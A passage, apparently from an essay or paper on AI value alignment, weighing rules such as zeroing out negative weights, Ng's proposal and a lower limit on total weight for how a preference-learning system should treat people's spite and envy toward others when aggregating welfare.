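A simpler policy, proposed in Russell's slides, is to "zero out" negative weights on other people, including those due to sadism, pride and envy. The designer would not need to classify motives, and the target of four spiteful people would have a weight of 1 again. The two fair-minded people would still get 10 coins each if the system had learned their β, because someone who is ahead and cares about fairness puts a positive weight on the other person. But the policy would also discard the negative weights that come from the chess game and from any wish for retribution.

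Dropping only the negative estimates also turns random errors into favoritism. Suppose fifty coworkers have no feelings about Bob, and each estimate of their weight on his payoff has a typical error of 0.29, as in the earlier example based on Stanley and colleagues' method. If the system keeps all fifty estimates, the errors partly cancel, but Bob's total weight is still negative almost a third of the time. If it drops only the negative estimates, the positive ones add 5.8 to his weight on average, and Bob counts nearly seven times as much as someone with no coworkers. Dropping the positive weights too, as the economist Ng proposed, would prevent this, but the system would then ignore kindness as well as malice.

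Another option is a lower limit on each person's total weight, such as 0.5. The spiteful group's target would then have a weight of 0.5 instead of −0.2. The system would still choose the equal split for the two fair-minded people, because the limit affects only the richer person's weight. But the limit would rule out punishing the thief for either Wanda's or Victor's sake, so any deterrence would have to come from comparing policies.

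Whichever rule the designer picks, the system should still use what it knows about malice to predict what people will do. In *Do Good Citizens Need Good Laws?*, Gilbert and Hayashi study a lawmaker who excludes people's concern for others from social welfare. This lawmaker can sometimes set lower damages for accidents when people sympathize with potential victims, presumably because sympathetic people already take care. Similarly, a system that gives no weight to a man's spite should still expect him to act on it, so it should not tell him where his enemy lives.

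Spite can also appear as an ordinary wish for oneself. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, treats personal preferences that rest on preferences about other people as a separate problem. For example, a man might ask for help buying the plot next to his enemy's house so that he can build a high wall there. He asks only for something he would own, so the system may find no negative weight to remove. But if his enemy keeps a full weight of 1, the lost sunlight counts against the wall, and the system would help only if the man gained more than his enemy lost.
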